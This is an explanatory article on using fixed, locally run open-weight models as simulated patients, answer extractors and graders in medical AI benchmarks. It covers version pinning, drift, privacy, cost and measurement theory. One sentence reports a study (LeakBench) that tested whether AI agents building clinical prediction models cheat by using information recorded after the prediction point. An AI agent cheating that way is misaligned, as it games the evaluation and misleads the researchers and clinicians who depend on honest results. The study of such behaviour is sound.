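# Fixing a locally run open-weight model as the simulated patient or answer extractor in AI benchmarks

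## How a benchmark uses one model to test another

A benchmark is a standard set of tasks, with a rule for scoring them, that researchers use to compare AI models. Older medical benchmarks resemble written exams. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, reads a full description of a patient and names the disease. Doctors rarely start with a full description, so they have to ask questions and judge when they know enough. To test that skill, many benchmarks now replace the written case with a conversation in which a second language model plays the patient.

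The *evaluated model* is the one whose ability the benchmark's builders want to measure, such as a model playing a doctor. A second model, the *simulator*, plays the patient (or, outside medicine, a customer). Often a third, the *extraction model*, reads the finished conversation and pulls out the diagnosis, and a fourth, the *grading model*, decides whether the diagnosis is right. Many papers call the grading model an LLM judge. Some builders pick one downloadable model for the supporting roles and run it on their own machines against every model they test, so that other people can repeat the result. How much this helps depends on how much the supporting models affect the score.

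### The human original

The format copies medical schools' use of standardised patients, people who have learned to portray a patient "in realistic and repeatable ways" (Lewis, Bohnert and colleagues, 2017, *The Association of Standardized Patient Educators (ASPE) Standards of Best Practice (SOBP)*). The review *Standardized Patients in Medical Education* dates the idea to 1963 and credits Howard Barrows, a medical educator in Los Angeles who spoke of "programmed patients". *Contextualizing the ASPE standards of best practice* (Wallace, Krebsbach and colleagues, 2026) dates it to the 1950s and credits both Barrows and Paula Stillman.

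As Lewis and colleagues explain, a performer may depart from the script to adapt to the student in teaching, but in a high-stakes exam should behave almost identically each time so that every candidate gets a fair and equal chance. A benchmark that ranks models needs the same consistency as an exam.

Human performers find it hard to withhold details until a candidate asks for them. For *Accuracy of portrayal by standardized patients* (2014), Baig, Beran and colleagues filmed part of an exam for foreign-trained doctors in Alberta. There were 142 candidates, so the organisers ran parallel tracks with a different performer in each. The scripts listed details that performers should give only if asked. In the station on acute abdominal pain, one performer volunteered information about the presenting complaint in all six of her filmed encounters, while the other five performers never did. All six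 performers volunteered something about gynaecological history at least once. Candidates who met a performer who volunteered information had less to find out. Using the same performer for everyone would have removed this unfairness between tracks, but it would not have stopped the volunteering.

### One consultation, from case file to score

*AgentClinic* (Schmidgall, Ziaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple version of the machine format. It has four roles: a doctor (the evaluated model), a patient, a "measurement" model that returns test results, and a moderator that grades the diagnosis. The cases come from licensing-exam questions, hospital records and published case challenges. Each case becomes a structured file, and each role receives only its own part.

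In an invented case, a 58-year-old man has had a dry cough for three months. He has never smoked, and his chest X-ray is clear. Four months ago he began taking lisinopril for his blood pressure. Lisinopril is an ACE inhibitor, and ACE inhibitors give some people a dry cough. The reference diagnosis is therefore "ACE-inhibitor cough".

The evaluated model starts with only an instruction to assess a man with a persistent cough. The simulator gets the symptoms and the history, including the tablets, but not the diagnosis, which it might reveal. The X-ray result goes to the measurement role, and only the grading model gets the diagnosis. Liang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models in Dynamic Clinical Decision-Making with Standardized Patient Cases*, built the MedSP1000 benchmark from teaching scripts for human standardised patients. To divide each script among the roles,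 they had an AI agent copy the source text into a packet for each role and then delete whatever that role must not see, so every remaining sentence traces back to the original script.

The simulator affects which facts the evaluated model learns, and when. Suppose the evaluated model, playing the doctor, asks how long the cough has lasted. A terse simulator replies only, "About three months." A chatty one adds that the cough started soon after the new blood-pressure tablets, which gives the evaluated model the decisive fact even though it never asked about medicines. This is *premature disclosure*, the same fault that Baig and colleagues recorded on film, and it makes the case easier for reasons unrelated to the doctor's skill.

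Benchmark builders try to control the simulated patient with rules. In *TeleMedBench* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), the simulator works through an ordered list of topics for the patient to raise. Each topic has a condition, written in ordinary language, for when it may come up, and the simulator may introduce at most one new topic in an ordinary turn. But the simulator itself judges whether each condition is met, so the rules' effectiveness depends on how well the model playing the patient follows them.

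The evaluated model may also ask about something the file does not cover. For example, it might ask about heartburn, because acid reflux is another common cause of a long-lasting cough. In *MedRoundsQA* (2026), another benchmark of medical conversations, the patient answers "No" when asked about a symptom missing from the notes, which would make reflux less likely and the case easier. In TeleMedBench, missing information normally stays unknown, but Zhu and colleagues let the simulator fill in a small detail if it is consistent with the case and a real patient could hardly claim not to know it. Heartburn seems to be such a detail, so the patient's answer, and therefore how likely reflux appears, may depend on which model plays the patient.

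Test results raise the same problem, but a builder can supply them without a language model. Schmidgall and colleagues use one and concede that it may introduce errors, and doctors who read the transcripts noticed that it sometimes left out values. *EviDx* (2026), a system for interactive diagnosis, instead uses an ordinary database program to look up the records.

AgentClinic normally gives the doctor 20 turns, and ordering a test uses one. When Schmidgall and colleagues cut the limit to 10, accuracy fell from 52% to 25%, partly because the doctor often gave no diagnosis. Raising the limit to 30 also lowered accuracy, to 43%. These figures come from GPT-4-generation models and are outdated as a measure of ability, but they show how much a turn limit can change a score when the cases and the doctor stay the same.

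TeleMedBench and MedSP1000 have no turn limit. TeleMedBench instructs the simulator to close the conversation once the patient's concerns are resolved and no questions remain. After that, the evaluated model, acting as the doctor, can only write up the notes. If the simulator playing the coughing man closes the conversation after six turns, a model that would have asked about medicines in the seventh can't do so. In MedSP1000, a separate controller ends the run when the source script contains no further stage.

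The extraction model turns the evaluated model's conclusion into an answer that a program can score. Suppose the evaluated model concludes that a man's new tablets may well be causing his cough, that reflux is also possible, and that he should see his own doctor about switching drugs. The extraction model could return "ACE-inhibitor cough", "side effect of medication", or both candidate causes without choosing between them. All three readings are defensible, but they may earn different marks. In TeleMedBench, the extraction model receives the conversation, the text of any documents the doctor received and the final note, but not the reference answer. This is a sensible precaution, because a model given the right diagnosis can easily read it into a vague paragraph.

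AgentClinic skips extraction. Its moderator receives the doctor's closing words and the correct diagnosis, and must reply Yes or No to whether they refer to the same disease.

The grading model decides whether the extracted answer is correct. If that answer is "side effect of medication", a strict grading model rejects it because it names neither the drug nor the class, while a lenient one accepts it. Schmidgall and colleagues acknowledge that they did not explore how far their results depend on the moderator's model or instructions. Other benchmarks grade more than the diagnosis. In MedSP1000, the grading model marks each item on a case's checklist as done or not done over the whole encounter. A doctor who completes six of ten items scores 60% on that case, and the overall score is the average across cases.

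A *fixed component* is a simulator, extraction model or grading model that stays the same for every evaluated model. TeleMedBench uses one simulator, Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash, to evaluate models from 12 families. Keeping a component fixed requires specifying it exactly, which a model's name alone does not do.

### What makes up a model's behaviour

A model's *weights* are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training has set. The software uses them to calculate a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Picking at random according to the probabilities is called *sampling*.

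*Temperature* is a setting that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the software picks a token. At temperature T, the software raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. For example, a simulated patient might have just produced "about three months", with only two possible continuations, a full stop with probability 0.6 and a comma that leads on to the tablets with probability 0.4. At temperature 1, he mentions the tablets in four runs out of ten. At 0.5, the odds become 0.36 to 0.16, so he mentions them in about three runs out of ten. At 0, the software by convention always takes the most likely token, so he never mentions them, though he would every time if the two probabilities were swapped.

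Benchmark builders often set temperature to 0 for this reason. *ClinDEF* (2025), a benchmark of clinical reasoning, does this for the models it accesses over the internet. It also sets top-p, which can restrict the pick to the most likely tokens, to 1.0, which means no restriction. *EviDx* uses a temperature of 0 for the diagnosing and grading models, and 0.1 and 0.3 for two stages of a consultant's work. Temperature 0 removes the deliberate randomness, but small differences in how computers do the arithmetic can still change the output.

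The *prompt* is the text that the model receives: its instructions, the case facts and the conversation so far. Chat models receive all this as one string. A *chat template* determines how the string is put together, including the markers that open and close each user turn. Two teams can write the same prompt word for word but give the model different strings if their templates differ.

A component is *pinned* when its builders have fixed and recorded the exact model files, software, settings and prompt it uses. *Automating Clinical Information Retrieval from Finnish Electronic Health Records* (2026) partly does this by listing each model's public repository and a commit hash. The hash is a long code that identifies one state of the repository, so it fixes the weights, the configuration files and the tokenizer, which cuts text into tokens. It does not cover the program that runs the model,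 the temperature or the prompt, which must be recorded separately.

### Hosted, local and open

A *hosted* model runs on a provider's machines, and users exchange text with it over the internet. A *locally run* model runs on machines where the research team controls the software and keeps its own copy of the weights. The provider of a hosted model can change the model or its infrastructure while keeping the same name. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* (2026) gives this as the reason why nobody can reproduce commercial model calls byte for byte. Such a change in a benchmark's component is called *drift*.

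*Open-weight* means that anyone can download the model's weights, but an open-weight model reached through a provider is still a hosted model. Liang and colleagues evaluated two large open-weight models. They ran Qwen-3.5 locally but reached DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, through its developer's official service. *EviDx* ran three models of about 8 billion parameters locally and used hosted versions of the far larger GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V3.2. *ClinDEF* ran two small Qwen models on a pair of consumer graphics cards and used hosted services for the other 13 models. Size probably explains much of why some models were run locally and others were hosted.

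Even when the original study used a hosted copy of an open-weight model, another team can later download the model and try to repeat the experiment, which is impossible with a closed model that its provider has withdrawn. But the team cannot be sure that the provider ran the same files with the same settings.

The developers of a *fully open* model also release the training data and the code that produced the weights. Outsiders who have only the weights can run a model but cannot check what it was trained on. AgentClinic draws many of its cases from a well-known set of exam questions, and Schmidgall and colleagues could not rule out that GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 had been trained on those questions. They could say only that the developers of Llama 2 and Mixtral, whose weights are public, do not report having used the set.

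### Three different goals

*Repeatability* means that the same team gets the same result when it runs the same set-up again. *Reproducibility* means that another team gets that result with the same set-up. *New Changes to Badging Terminology*, from ACM, the main professional society for computing, defines reproduced results as "different team, same experimental setup". Until 2020 ACM called this "replication" and used "reproducibility" for something else, so older papers may have the words reversed. "The same result" can mean identical transcripts, the same average score within some margin, or only the same ranking of models.

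A benchmark score also needs *validity*, which means it measures what the benchmark's builders claim. Chen (2026) argues in *When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* that a score depends on the whole test apparatus, not only on the evaluated model. If changing the apparatus changes the score but the ability under test stays the same, Chen counts that as a failure of validity.

The simulator for the man with the cough could be pinned, run locally at temperature 0 and mention the tablets in its first reply every time. The builders would then get the same score on Monday and Friday, and a laboratory abroad could download the files and get it too. But the score would be almost useless for judging whether a model knows to ask about medicines, because no model would need to ask. Conversely, a hosted simulator might behave just as a well-trained human performer would, but become unavailable when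 its provider retires it. Pinning a local copy directly helps with repeatability and reproducibility, but it doesn't by itself make a patient realistic or a grading model fair.

Saving the outputs is an easier way to let others check a result. *A knowledge-guided agentic framework for mitigating patient-context ambiguity in health queries* stores its prompts, model outputs and file hashes so that anyone can recalculate its tables without calling a model, and it treats any new live call as a new replication attempt. This works well for checking published numbers, but it doesn't help someone test a new model, which will ask the patient its own questions in its own order and need a working simulator to answer them.

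## What benchmark builders fix, and the reasons they give

Benchmark builders must choose which model plays the patient and how other teams will get it. They explain these choices in their papers and method pages. Those who run a downloadable model themselves mostly give four reasons: the version can't change without their knowledge, patient records stay private, running costs are low, and they can check every setting.

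### Eight candidates for one patient

In *PatientSim*, Kyung, Chung and colleagues (2025) built a simulated emergency-department patient and tried eight models in the role before choosing one. Each patient combines a profile from real hospital records with one of 37 personas, such as an impatient person with basic English and a poor memory for past illnesses. Two of the models were hosted, Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The team ran the other six, all open-weight, on its own machines. GPT-4o mini played the doctor throughout, and Gemini-2.5-Flash graded the conversations.

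The table shows five of the eight candidates. The persona and whole-conversation scores run from 1 to 4. The last column gives the share of informative sentences in which the patient added something not in the profile.

| Model playing the patient | Where it ran | Fit to persona | Statements about the profile that match it | Consistency over the whole conversation | Sentences with added details |
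|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | Locally | 3.68 | 98.1% | 3.43 | 39% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | Hosted | 3.57 | 97.8% | 3.50 | 32% |
| GPT-4o mini | Hosted | 3.61 | 96.8% | 3.35 | 43% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | Locally | 3.46 | 95.4% | 3.40 | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Locally | 3.54 | 94.4% | 3.24 | 49% |

Kyung and colleagues chose Llama 3.3 70B, the strongest open-weight model overall. It also had a higher average persona score than both hosted models, but its lead over Gemini comes from only one of the five criteria, the portrayal of highly confused patients, on which Llama scored 4.00 and Gemini 3.38. Across the other four, Gemini is slightly ahead, 3.62 to 3.60. Gemini was also grading its own performance, which may have helped it. The best local and hosted models therefore seem to have performed about equally well.

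A model's size didn't reliably predict how well it played its role. The 8-billion-parameter Llama made more factual errors than the larger models, but it kept to its personas better than a Qwen model nine times its size. A builder therefore can't assume that the biggest model that fits on the available hardware is the best choice.

Four doctors then held 108 conversations with the Llama patient and gave it an average of 3.89 out of 4 across six criteria. This is good evidence that doctors found the patient convincing, but it doesn't show that Llama was the best choice, because they didn't talk to the other seven candidates.

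The prompt also makes the choice of model matter more, because it depends on how well Llama follows instructions. It gives the simulator the patient's diagnosis with an instruction not to reveal it, whereas AgentClinic withholds the diagnosis from its simulated patient. The prompt also asks the simulator to reveal details gradually and not to volunteer everything.

Only the simulated patient in this study is a local model. Another team can download Llama 3.3 70B and run the same patient, but to repeat the comparison of the eight candidates, they would also need the versions of GPT-4o mini and Gemini-2.5-Flash used in the original study.

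### Keeping the same version

The argument about versions goes back at least to 2023, when researchers commonly used OpenAI's hosted GPT-4 as a grading model. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2023) trained PandaLM, a 7-billion-parameter grader that people could run themselves, partly so that users would not have to send test data to an outside service. Kim, Shin and colleagues (2023) trained Prometheus, a 13-billion-parameter grader, and objected to proprietary graders because of their secrecy, "uncontrolled versioning" and cost. They trained Prometheus on feedback written by GPT-4, so it inherited some of GPT-4's standards, but OpenAI could not alter it afterwards.

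Alisch, Murthy and colleagues (2026) make the argument more precisely in *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents*. They let 50 AI agents message one another freely on three imitation social platforms, and ran the same small society ten times to see which friendships formed again. If the model had changed between runs, they could not have attributed the differences to chance. Their study is not a benchmark, but a benchmark builder who tests ten doctors over several weeks has the same problem, because a change in the simulated patient could look like a difference between the doctors.

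Alisch and colleagues pinned the model by recording *digests* for its weights and for the *serving image*, a packaged copy of the software that runs it. A digest is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character of the file produces a different code. They object that commercial services are "versioned by name rather than by digest" and that providers update them without notice.

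However, a result that recurs in every run may still be specific to the pinned model. Pinning made the results for Qwen3.5, the main model in this study, easier to trust, but other models behaved differently. An agent kept up sustained contact with about three others on average when running on Qwen3.5, and with 39 of the 49 available when running on Gemini 3.8 Flash. Particular pairs formed again more often than chance would predict in the ten Qwen runs, but not in ten runs with Llama 4 Scout.

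Gumus (2026) found in *EvidenceAgentBench* that running a model locally doesn't guarantee that its version stays fixed. The benchmark tests AI agents on clinical questions, lets them search the medical literature, and compares their answers with recent Cochrane reviews, which are systematic summaries of medical research. It uses a fixed grading model, Gemma 4 with 31 billion parameters, but no simulated patient. The grader checks whether an answer meets each criterion on a marking scheme. Gumus ran four evaluated models and three graders on one laptop, and stored the grader's version with every score.

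Ollama, the program that ran all these models, updated itself during the study, and the logs did not record its version. Gumus had not specified a temperature or top-p for the evaluated models, so they used Ollama's defaults. The update changed the default top-p from 1.0 to 0.95 between the main run and a follow-up in which the models could send twice as many messages. Two models' scores rose by almost 0.3 on a 0-to-1 scale in that follow-up. The extra messages probably explain most of the rise, but Gumus did not measure the effect of the changed setting. The main grader was less exposed to changes in the defaults because Gumus had set its temperature to 0.

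A model's name may not identify a fixed version, even when the model runs on a laptop. One of the four evaluated models has the tag "latest", which in Ollama's library points to whatever version the publisher currently offers under that tag. Gumus's own copy would not change by itself, but someone who downloads "latest" next year could get different files.

### Private records

Kyung and colleagues describe their locally run simulated patient as a privacy-compliant tool. Its profiles come from MIMIC, a collection of hospital records with patients' identities removed. Researchers may use MIMIC only under an agreement, which they could break by sending records to an ordinary chatbot service.

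But the same team ran hosted models on the same records. It used GPT-4o mini through a Microsoft service, after opting out of human review of the data, and Gemini through Google's cloud platform. The agreement therefore limited which services the team could use and on what terms, but did not require it to run every model locally. Even when Llama played the patient, the hosted models acting as doctor and grader still received the patient's statements.

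The privacy argument is stronger when records can't leave the hospital. In *LeakBench*, Bao, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents that build clinical prediction models cheat by using information recorded after the moment of prediction. Part of their data covers 1.94 million admissions to 14 hospitals. They analysed these records only inside the hospitals' controlled computer systems and released only aggregate results. Under rules like these, a simulator that had to read individual records would also need to run inside the hospital.

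Gumus argues that a local grader would protect privacy in future uses. The benchmark contains no patient data, but a hospital might one day want to grade answers that do, and a grader on a laptop could do this without sending those answers anywhere. Gumus calls running the grader locally "a design choice rather than a cost workaround". The set-up is not fully isolated, though, because the evaluated models send their literature searches over the internet.

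### What it costs

Gumus completed 940 runs in about 35 hours of laptop time and paid no model provider. Kyung and colleagues needed four workstation graphics cards to run their 70-billion-parameter simulated patient. Each consultation took about three minutes, so 108 in sequence would take about five and a half hours. Many university groups could afford either setup.

Anyone can download the weights, but Alisch and colleagues used 32 H100s, which are expensive data-centre chips, so few groups could repeat their ten runs at that scale. They also haven't released the program that runs the simulated society, so an outside team would have to write its own.

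Whether running a model locally saves money depends on the model's size and the equipment a team already has. A hosted service charges for every conversation each time someone tests a new model. A local simulator adds little cost per conversation once the hardware is in place, but a team without suitable hardware can't use one. Such a team may find it easier to repeat an experiment with a hosted model, at least until the provider withdraws it.

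### Checking the settings

A team that controls the software can also see exactly what text the model receives and which sampling settings apply. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, lists six things to record so that others can repeat a study:

- the model's weights
- the chat template
- the sampling settings, such as temperature
- the *seeds*, numbers that start the software's random-number generator, so that the same seed should lead to the same random picks
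- the protocol for sending requests to the model
- the host, meaning the machine or company that runs the model

Rosenthal's study tested a language model that set targets for a simulated distillation column, which separates liquids in a chemical plant. The list suits a simulated patient just as well, even though the patient is not the model being tested. Rosenthal argues that closed commercial services weaken at least three of the six items on it, because providers withdraw old versions, update models silently and don't show their chat templates.

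The study's main model also illustrates the problem. DeepSeek-V4-Flash has public weights, but Rosenthal used a hosted copy. Rosenthal instructed the model not to reason at length before answering, but the provider's chat template did not apply the instruction, so the responses still included the reasoning. Another team could download the same weights, copy all of Rosenthal's request settings, and get different behavior because the instruction works on their copy. Rosenthal therefore distinguishes the mode a user requests from the mode the host delivers.

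The entry for weights also needs care, because people often run compressed copies. Gumus used a version of the Gemma grader that stores its weights as 4-bit numbers, which are less precise than the originals but use much less memory. Gumus warns that a different compression level may give different results, so "Gemma 4, 31 billion parameters" does not fully describe the grader.

Another reason Alisch and colleagues wanted full access was that they measured the emotions the agents expressed in their written reasoning, which commercial providers hide or only summarize. They also checked that no program between the agents and the model was adding its own settings. Benchmark builders could use the same access to find out why a simulated patient revealed a fact nobody had asked about.

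Builders with access to the settings choose them differently. Kyung and colleagues set the patient's temperature to 0.7, so that its answers would vary, and fixed the seed at 42. Gumus fixed the grader's seed. Alisch and colleagues fixed no seeds, because they wanted to see which patterns survived random variation. All three choices make sense for their purposes, but a reader has to know which one a builder made before judging what "the same result" means.

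### A patient without a language model

A builder who mainly wants an unchanging patient can do without a language model in that role. For *MedConsultBench*, for example, Qiao, Huang and colleagues (2026) collected doctors' questions from 35,792 real online consultations and sorted them into 100 types, such as questions about when a symptom began or what medicines the patient takes. During a test, a program matches the evaluated model's question to the nearest type, looks up the case facts for that type, and puts them into a ready-made sentence.

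Suppose this program played the man whose cough comes from his blood-pressure tablets. A question about his medicines would match the medication type and release the name of the drug. A question about how long he had been coughing would release only the duration, and the program couldn't add the tablets unless the builders had filed them under the same type. When a question fits none of the types, the program gives a standard deflection rather than the "No" used in MedRoundsQA.

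A program that only releases stored facts gives every evaluated model the same case. In PatientSim, by contrast, Llama 3.3 70B added at least one detail from outside the profile in 39% of its informative sentences. Doctors found these details highly plausible, at 3.91 out of 4 on average, but plausible details can still differ from one conversation to the next.

The drawback is that every question has to fit one of 100 types. If the evaluated model asks the coughing man whether anything in his life changed around the time the cough started, a human patient might well mention the tablets. The program might treat this as a question about timing and repeat the duration, so a good but unusual question would yield no new information. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that their simulated patient lacks the randomness and noise of real conversations, and that real patients may be unreliable because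 of distress, bias or a poor understanding of health.

The benchmark still uses a language model to grade parts of the consultation, such as whether the doctor's replies to follow-up questions address the patient's concern. To check how consistent such grading is, Qiao and colleagues had a hosted Claude model grade the same outputs twice. The correlation between the two sets of scores ranged from 0.82 to 0.92, depending on the measure, where 1 is a perfect correlation.

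### Several graders instead of one

A single pinned grader can be consistently biased, for instance toward answers from models in its own family. Artificial Analysis, which ranks models from many developers, describes a way to limit this in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Its AA-Briefcase test, which covers office work on long projects, uses three hosted graders to mark the work against a checklist: Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview from Google. One grader decides each checklist item, and that item always goes to the same grader.

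The same grader therefore scores a given point for every evaluated model, as it would with a single fixed grader, but no one company's model determines the whole score. Because only one of the three graders scores each item, they don't correct one another's mistakes. In another test, MLCR-AA, Artificial Analysis uses the majority vote of three graders.

Gumus's results support using more than one grader. A second local grader from a different model family agreed with Gemma on 94% of decisions in the main part of the benchmark, but the two disagreed sharply about the penalty for citing an irrelevant source. In a set of 169 answers, mostly from runs where the Cochrane review was hidden, the second grader imposed this penalty on 43% and Gemma on 1%. The disagreement changed the rankings. In the main part of the benchmark, under Gumus's ranking rule, the second grader's scores separated three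 pairs of evaluated models, while Gemma's separated none.

A third local grader imposed the penalty on 5% of the same answers, much closer to Gemma's rate. No doctor has graded the answers yet, so this doesn't prove Gemma right. Gumus also accepted the second grader only after checking that its agreement with Gemma on a small sample fell within a set range, so the 94% is not completely independent evidence. Still, someone who used only Gemma would not have known that the ranking depended on this penalty.

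All these graders ran on a laptop, so a builder can have both a panel and pinned models. A hosted panel gives access to stronger models, but any of its several providers can change or withdraw a grader. Artificial Analysis freezes each model's AA-Briefcase rating when it adds the model to its overall index. A later change in a hosted grader could therefore affect the ratings of new models but not older ones.

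Hosted graders can also last. Artificial Analysis still grades HealthBench, a 2025 benchmark of health conversations, with GPT-4.1, the grader its builders used. But its version of Surge AI's GDP.pdf, a test of reasoning over long documents, uses a different grader from the original and gives models the documents in a different form. Artificial Analysis warns that its scores are not directly comparable with Surge AI's.

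### Choosing the most faithful patient

The best argument for a hosted simulator, such as the one TeleMedBench uses, is that simulating the patient faithfully matters more than keeping the same model, because pinning a model does not correct its wrong answers. A builder might reasonably prefer the best model available now to one that will still be available in five years.

In the PatientSim comparison, Gemini added fewer details of its own than Llama, was more consistent over whole conversations, and scored a little higher for realism (3.37 to 3.28). These differences are small, Gemini was the grader, and newer models of both kinds have since appeared. The results are therefore only weak evidence for choosing a hosted model as the patient, but better evidence for avoiding very small local models, which made clearly more factual errors.

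A hosted copy of an open-weight model is a possible compromise. It spares the original team the cost of hardware, and Rosenthal points out that other teams can call the same service or run the weights themselves. But as the trouble with the chat template shows, the hosted and local copies may not behave alike.

### How far these documents can be trusted

Design documents are good evidence of what builders intended and which settings they chose. Builders sometimes disclose failures too, as Gumus did with the unlogged software updates and Rosenthal did with the ignored instruction. But explaining a choice does not test it. To find out whether version changes distort a benchmark, someone would have to send a hosted component the same inputs over many months and compare the replies. A different team would have to install a pinned component on other machines and check whether it produces the same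 scores to find out whether pinning solves the problem. Alisch and colleagues repeated their own runs on their own servers, which tests only repeatability.

The evidence about fidelity has a similar gap. Kyung and colleagues graded how well eight models played a patient, but they used the same doctor model each time, so their results don't show whether the choice of patient changes which doctor ranks first. Llama scored 3.43 for consistency and Gemini scored 3.50. Choosing one over the other might not affect a ranking of doctors, or the scores might hide errors that hurt some doctors more than others.

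## What measurement theory says a fixed component can and cannot remove

A simulated patient can change the ranking of doctors if it helps some more than others, but not if it makes every doctor's job easier by the same amount. Statisticians who study exams and psychology experiments separated these two effects decades ago, and their methods apply to benchmarks with little change.

### The parts of a score

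Take a single conversation between one evaluated model and one simulator about one case. Its score is a sum:

score = overall mean + evaluated model + simulator + interaction effect + case effects + run noise

- The overall mean is the average score across all the evaluated models, simulators and cases.
- The evaluated-model term is the distance between that model's own average and the overall mean. Builders want to know this number.
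- The simulator term, or *main effect*, is the amount by which a simulator raises or lowers scores for all evaluated models alike. A chatty patient who volunteers his blood-pressure tablets raises the average.
- The interaction effect belongs to one pairing of evaluated model and simulator. The chatty patient does more for a doctor who never asks about medicines than for one who always asks.
- Case effects cover several things. Some cases are harder than others, some suit a particular evaluated model, and a simulator may play some cases better than others. A particular doctor and patient may also go wrong together on one case only.
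- Run noise is whatever changes when the same doctor, patient and case meet again.

*Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) uses the same sum for benchmarks scored by a grading model, which takes the simulator's place.

### What cancels and what stays

When two evaluated models meet the same simulator, its main effect adds the same number of points to both scores, so it cancels out of the difference between them. This matters because main effects can be large. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade the same student essays, and differences in the graders' average severity accounted for 16.7% of the total variation in scores. If one evaluated model had a harsh grader and another had a lenient one, the difference between their scores would partly reflect the graders.

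The interaction effect does not drop out. Suppose two evaluated models, A and B, each face two simulators:

| | Simulator 1 | Simulator 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| Model B | 64 | 66 | 65 |
| Average | 67 | 63 | 65 |

Scores average 2 points above the overall mean with simulator 1, the easier patient, and 2 points below it with simulator 2. Models A and B have the same average, so without interaction effects both would score 67 with simulator 1 and 63 with simulator 2. With simulator 1, A actually scores 70 and B scores 64, so interaction effects of +3 and −3 account for all of A's 6-point lead. With simulator 2, the interaction effects have the opposite signs, and B leads by 6. If simulator 2 had only lowered both models' scores by 4 points, A would have scored 66 and B 60, and A would still have led by 6.

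A builder who uses only simulator 1 sees scores of 70 and 64. Rerunning the benchmark makes those scores more precise, and pinning the simulator lets a laboratory abroad reproduce them, but neither changes the 6-point lead. The builder also cannot detect the problem from these results, because A's score combines its ability with its fit with that simulator. Separating the two requires results from a second simulator.

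The tie at 65 is not the final truth either. It is an average over two simulators, and a third might favour A.

*Random effects structure for confirmatory hypothesis testing* (Barr, Levy and colleagues, 2013) illustrates the same point with cat food. A manufacturer compares two recipes by serving each once a day for 28 days, which gives 56 measurements but from only seven cats. A cat that prefers one recipe distorts the comparison, whereas a cat with a large appetite doesn't, because it eats more of both. Feeding the cat with the preference for another month only measures that preference more exactly. A benchmark with one simulator is like a trial with one cat, because more runs measure any tendency of that simulator to favour one model more exactly but don't remove it.

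### Why more cases don't solve the problem

How much this matters depends on how large the interaction effects usually are. *Generalizability theory* provides a way to calculate this. Lee Cronbach and colleagues set it out in 1972, and researchers have long used it to study exam marking. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains that the theory concerns how far a score from one set of conditions would hold under others that the researcher considers equally acceptable. A researcher first estimates how much each part of the score varies, then calculates how reliable different designs would be.

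In a *fully crossed* design, every evaluated model meets every simulator on every case, the same number of times. If the simulators and cases are random draws from the larger sets that the builders care about, the variance of the difference between two evaluated models' average scores is

2[σ²_as/n_s + σ²_ac/n_c + σ²_asc/(n_s·n_c) + σ²_e/(n_s·n_c·n_r)]

A variance is an average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, gives the typical size of an error in points. The symbols mean:

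- n_s, n_c and n_r: the number of simulators, the number of cases, and the number of runs of each combination
- σ²_as: the variance of the interaction effects between evaluated models and simulators
- σ²_ac: the variance of the effects that tie particular evaluated models to particular cases
- σ²_asc: the variance of effects that appear only when one evaluated model, one simulator and one case come together
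- σ²_e: the variance of the run noise

The 2 is there because each of the two evaluated models contributes its own errors. The simulators' main effects and case difficulty don't appear, because they are the same for both models.

Only n_s, the number of simulators, divides the first term, so with one simulator that term equals σ²_as however many cases the benchmark has. Averaging over more cases cancels errors that differ in direction between conversations, but A's advantage with simulator 1 remains because it has the same direction in every conversation.

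To illustrate the trade-off with invented figures, suppose that each case carries up to 100 marks, that σ²_as is 9, σ²_ac is 400, σ²_asc is 100 and σ²_e is 400, and that the builders can expand a study from 100 to 400 conversations per evaluated model.

| Design | Conversations per evaluated model | Standard deviation of the difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 simulator, 100 cases, 1 run | 100 | 6.0 points |
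| 1 simulator, 100 cases, 4 runs | 400 | 5.5 points |
| 1 simulator, 400 cases, 1 run | 400 | 4.7 points |
| 4 simulators, 100 cases, 1 run | 400 | 3.9 points |
| 1 simulator, unlimited cases | unlimited | 4.2 points |

With these figures, four simulators on 100 cases do better than one simulator on an unlimited supply of cases. If σ²_as were close to zero, the extra conversations would be better used on new cases.

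Kishore works through a similar example, also with artificial data, in which three language models grade 120 requests written by learners of English. Each grader uses four wordings of the marking instructions and repeats every rating five times. Repeated ratings from one grader with one wording agree very well, with a median coefficient of 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But if other graders and wordings count as equally acceptable, the *generalizability coefficient* for a single rating is only 0.74. This coefficient is the share of the variance in scores that reflects real differences between the requests. It rises to 0.78 with the average of five runs, or to 0.87 with three graders used once each, which takes fewer calls.

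Even perfect repeatability can be uninformative. In a pilot for *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026), a grading model gave the same scores on both occasions, which produced a reliability coefficient of 1.000 and would have done so however bad the grading was. Stored replies can also produce this result. Anand found that the service that passed requests to the graders initially returned an identical stored copy of an old reply for 99.8% of the repeats.

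Anand's main study uses about 350,000 real judgments, in which nine graders scored the answers of 42 systems (14 models with three prompts each) to questions from well-known benchmarks of chat models. With one grader, even unlimited questions can't raise the generalizability coefficient above σ²_a/(σ²_a + σ²_aj), where σ²_a is the variance of real differences between systems and σ²_aj is the variance of the interaction effects between systems and graders. Adding questions doesn't reduce σ²_aj. For MT-Bench, one of those benchmarks, this ceiling was 0.600, well below the conventional target of 0.8.

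But three of the nine graders were included to widen the range: a deliberately weak one, an outdated one, and a second copy of another grader reached through a different provider. With only the six current graders, MT-Bench's ceiling rose to 0.798, and the ceilings for the other three question sets were between 0.829 and 0.929. A single good grader was therefore adequate for most of the sets. The six came from only two companies, so a wider selection might have given lower ceilings.

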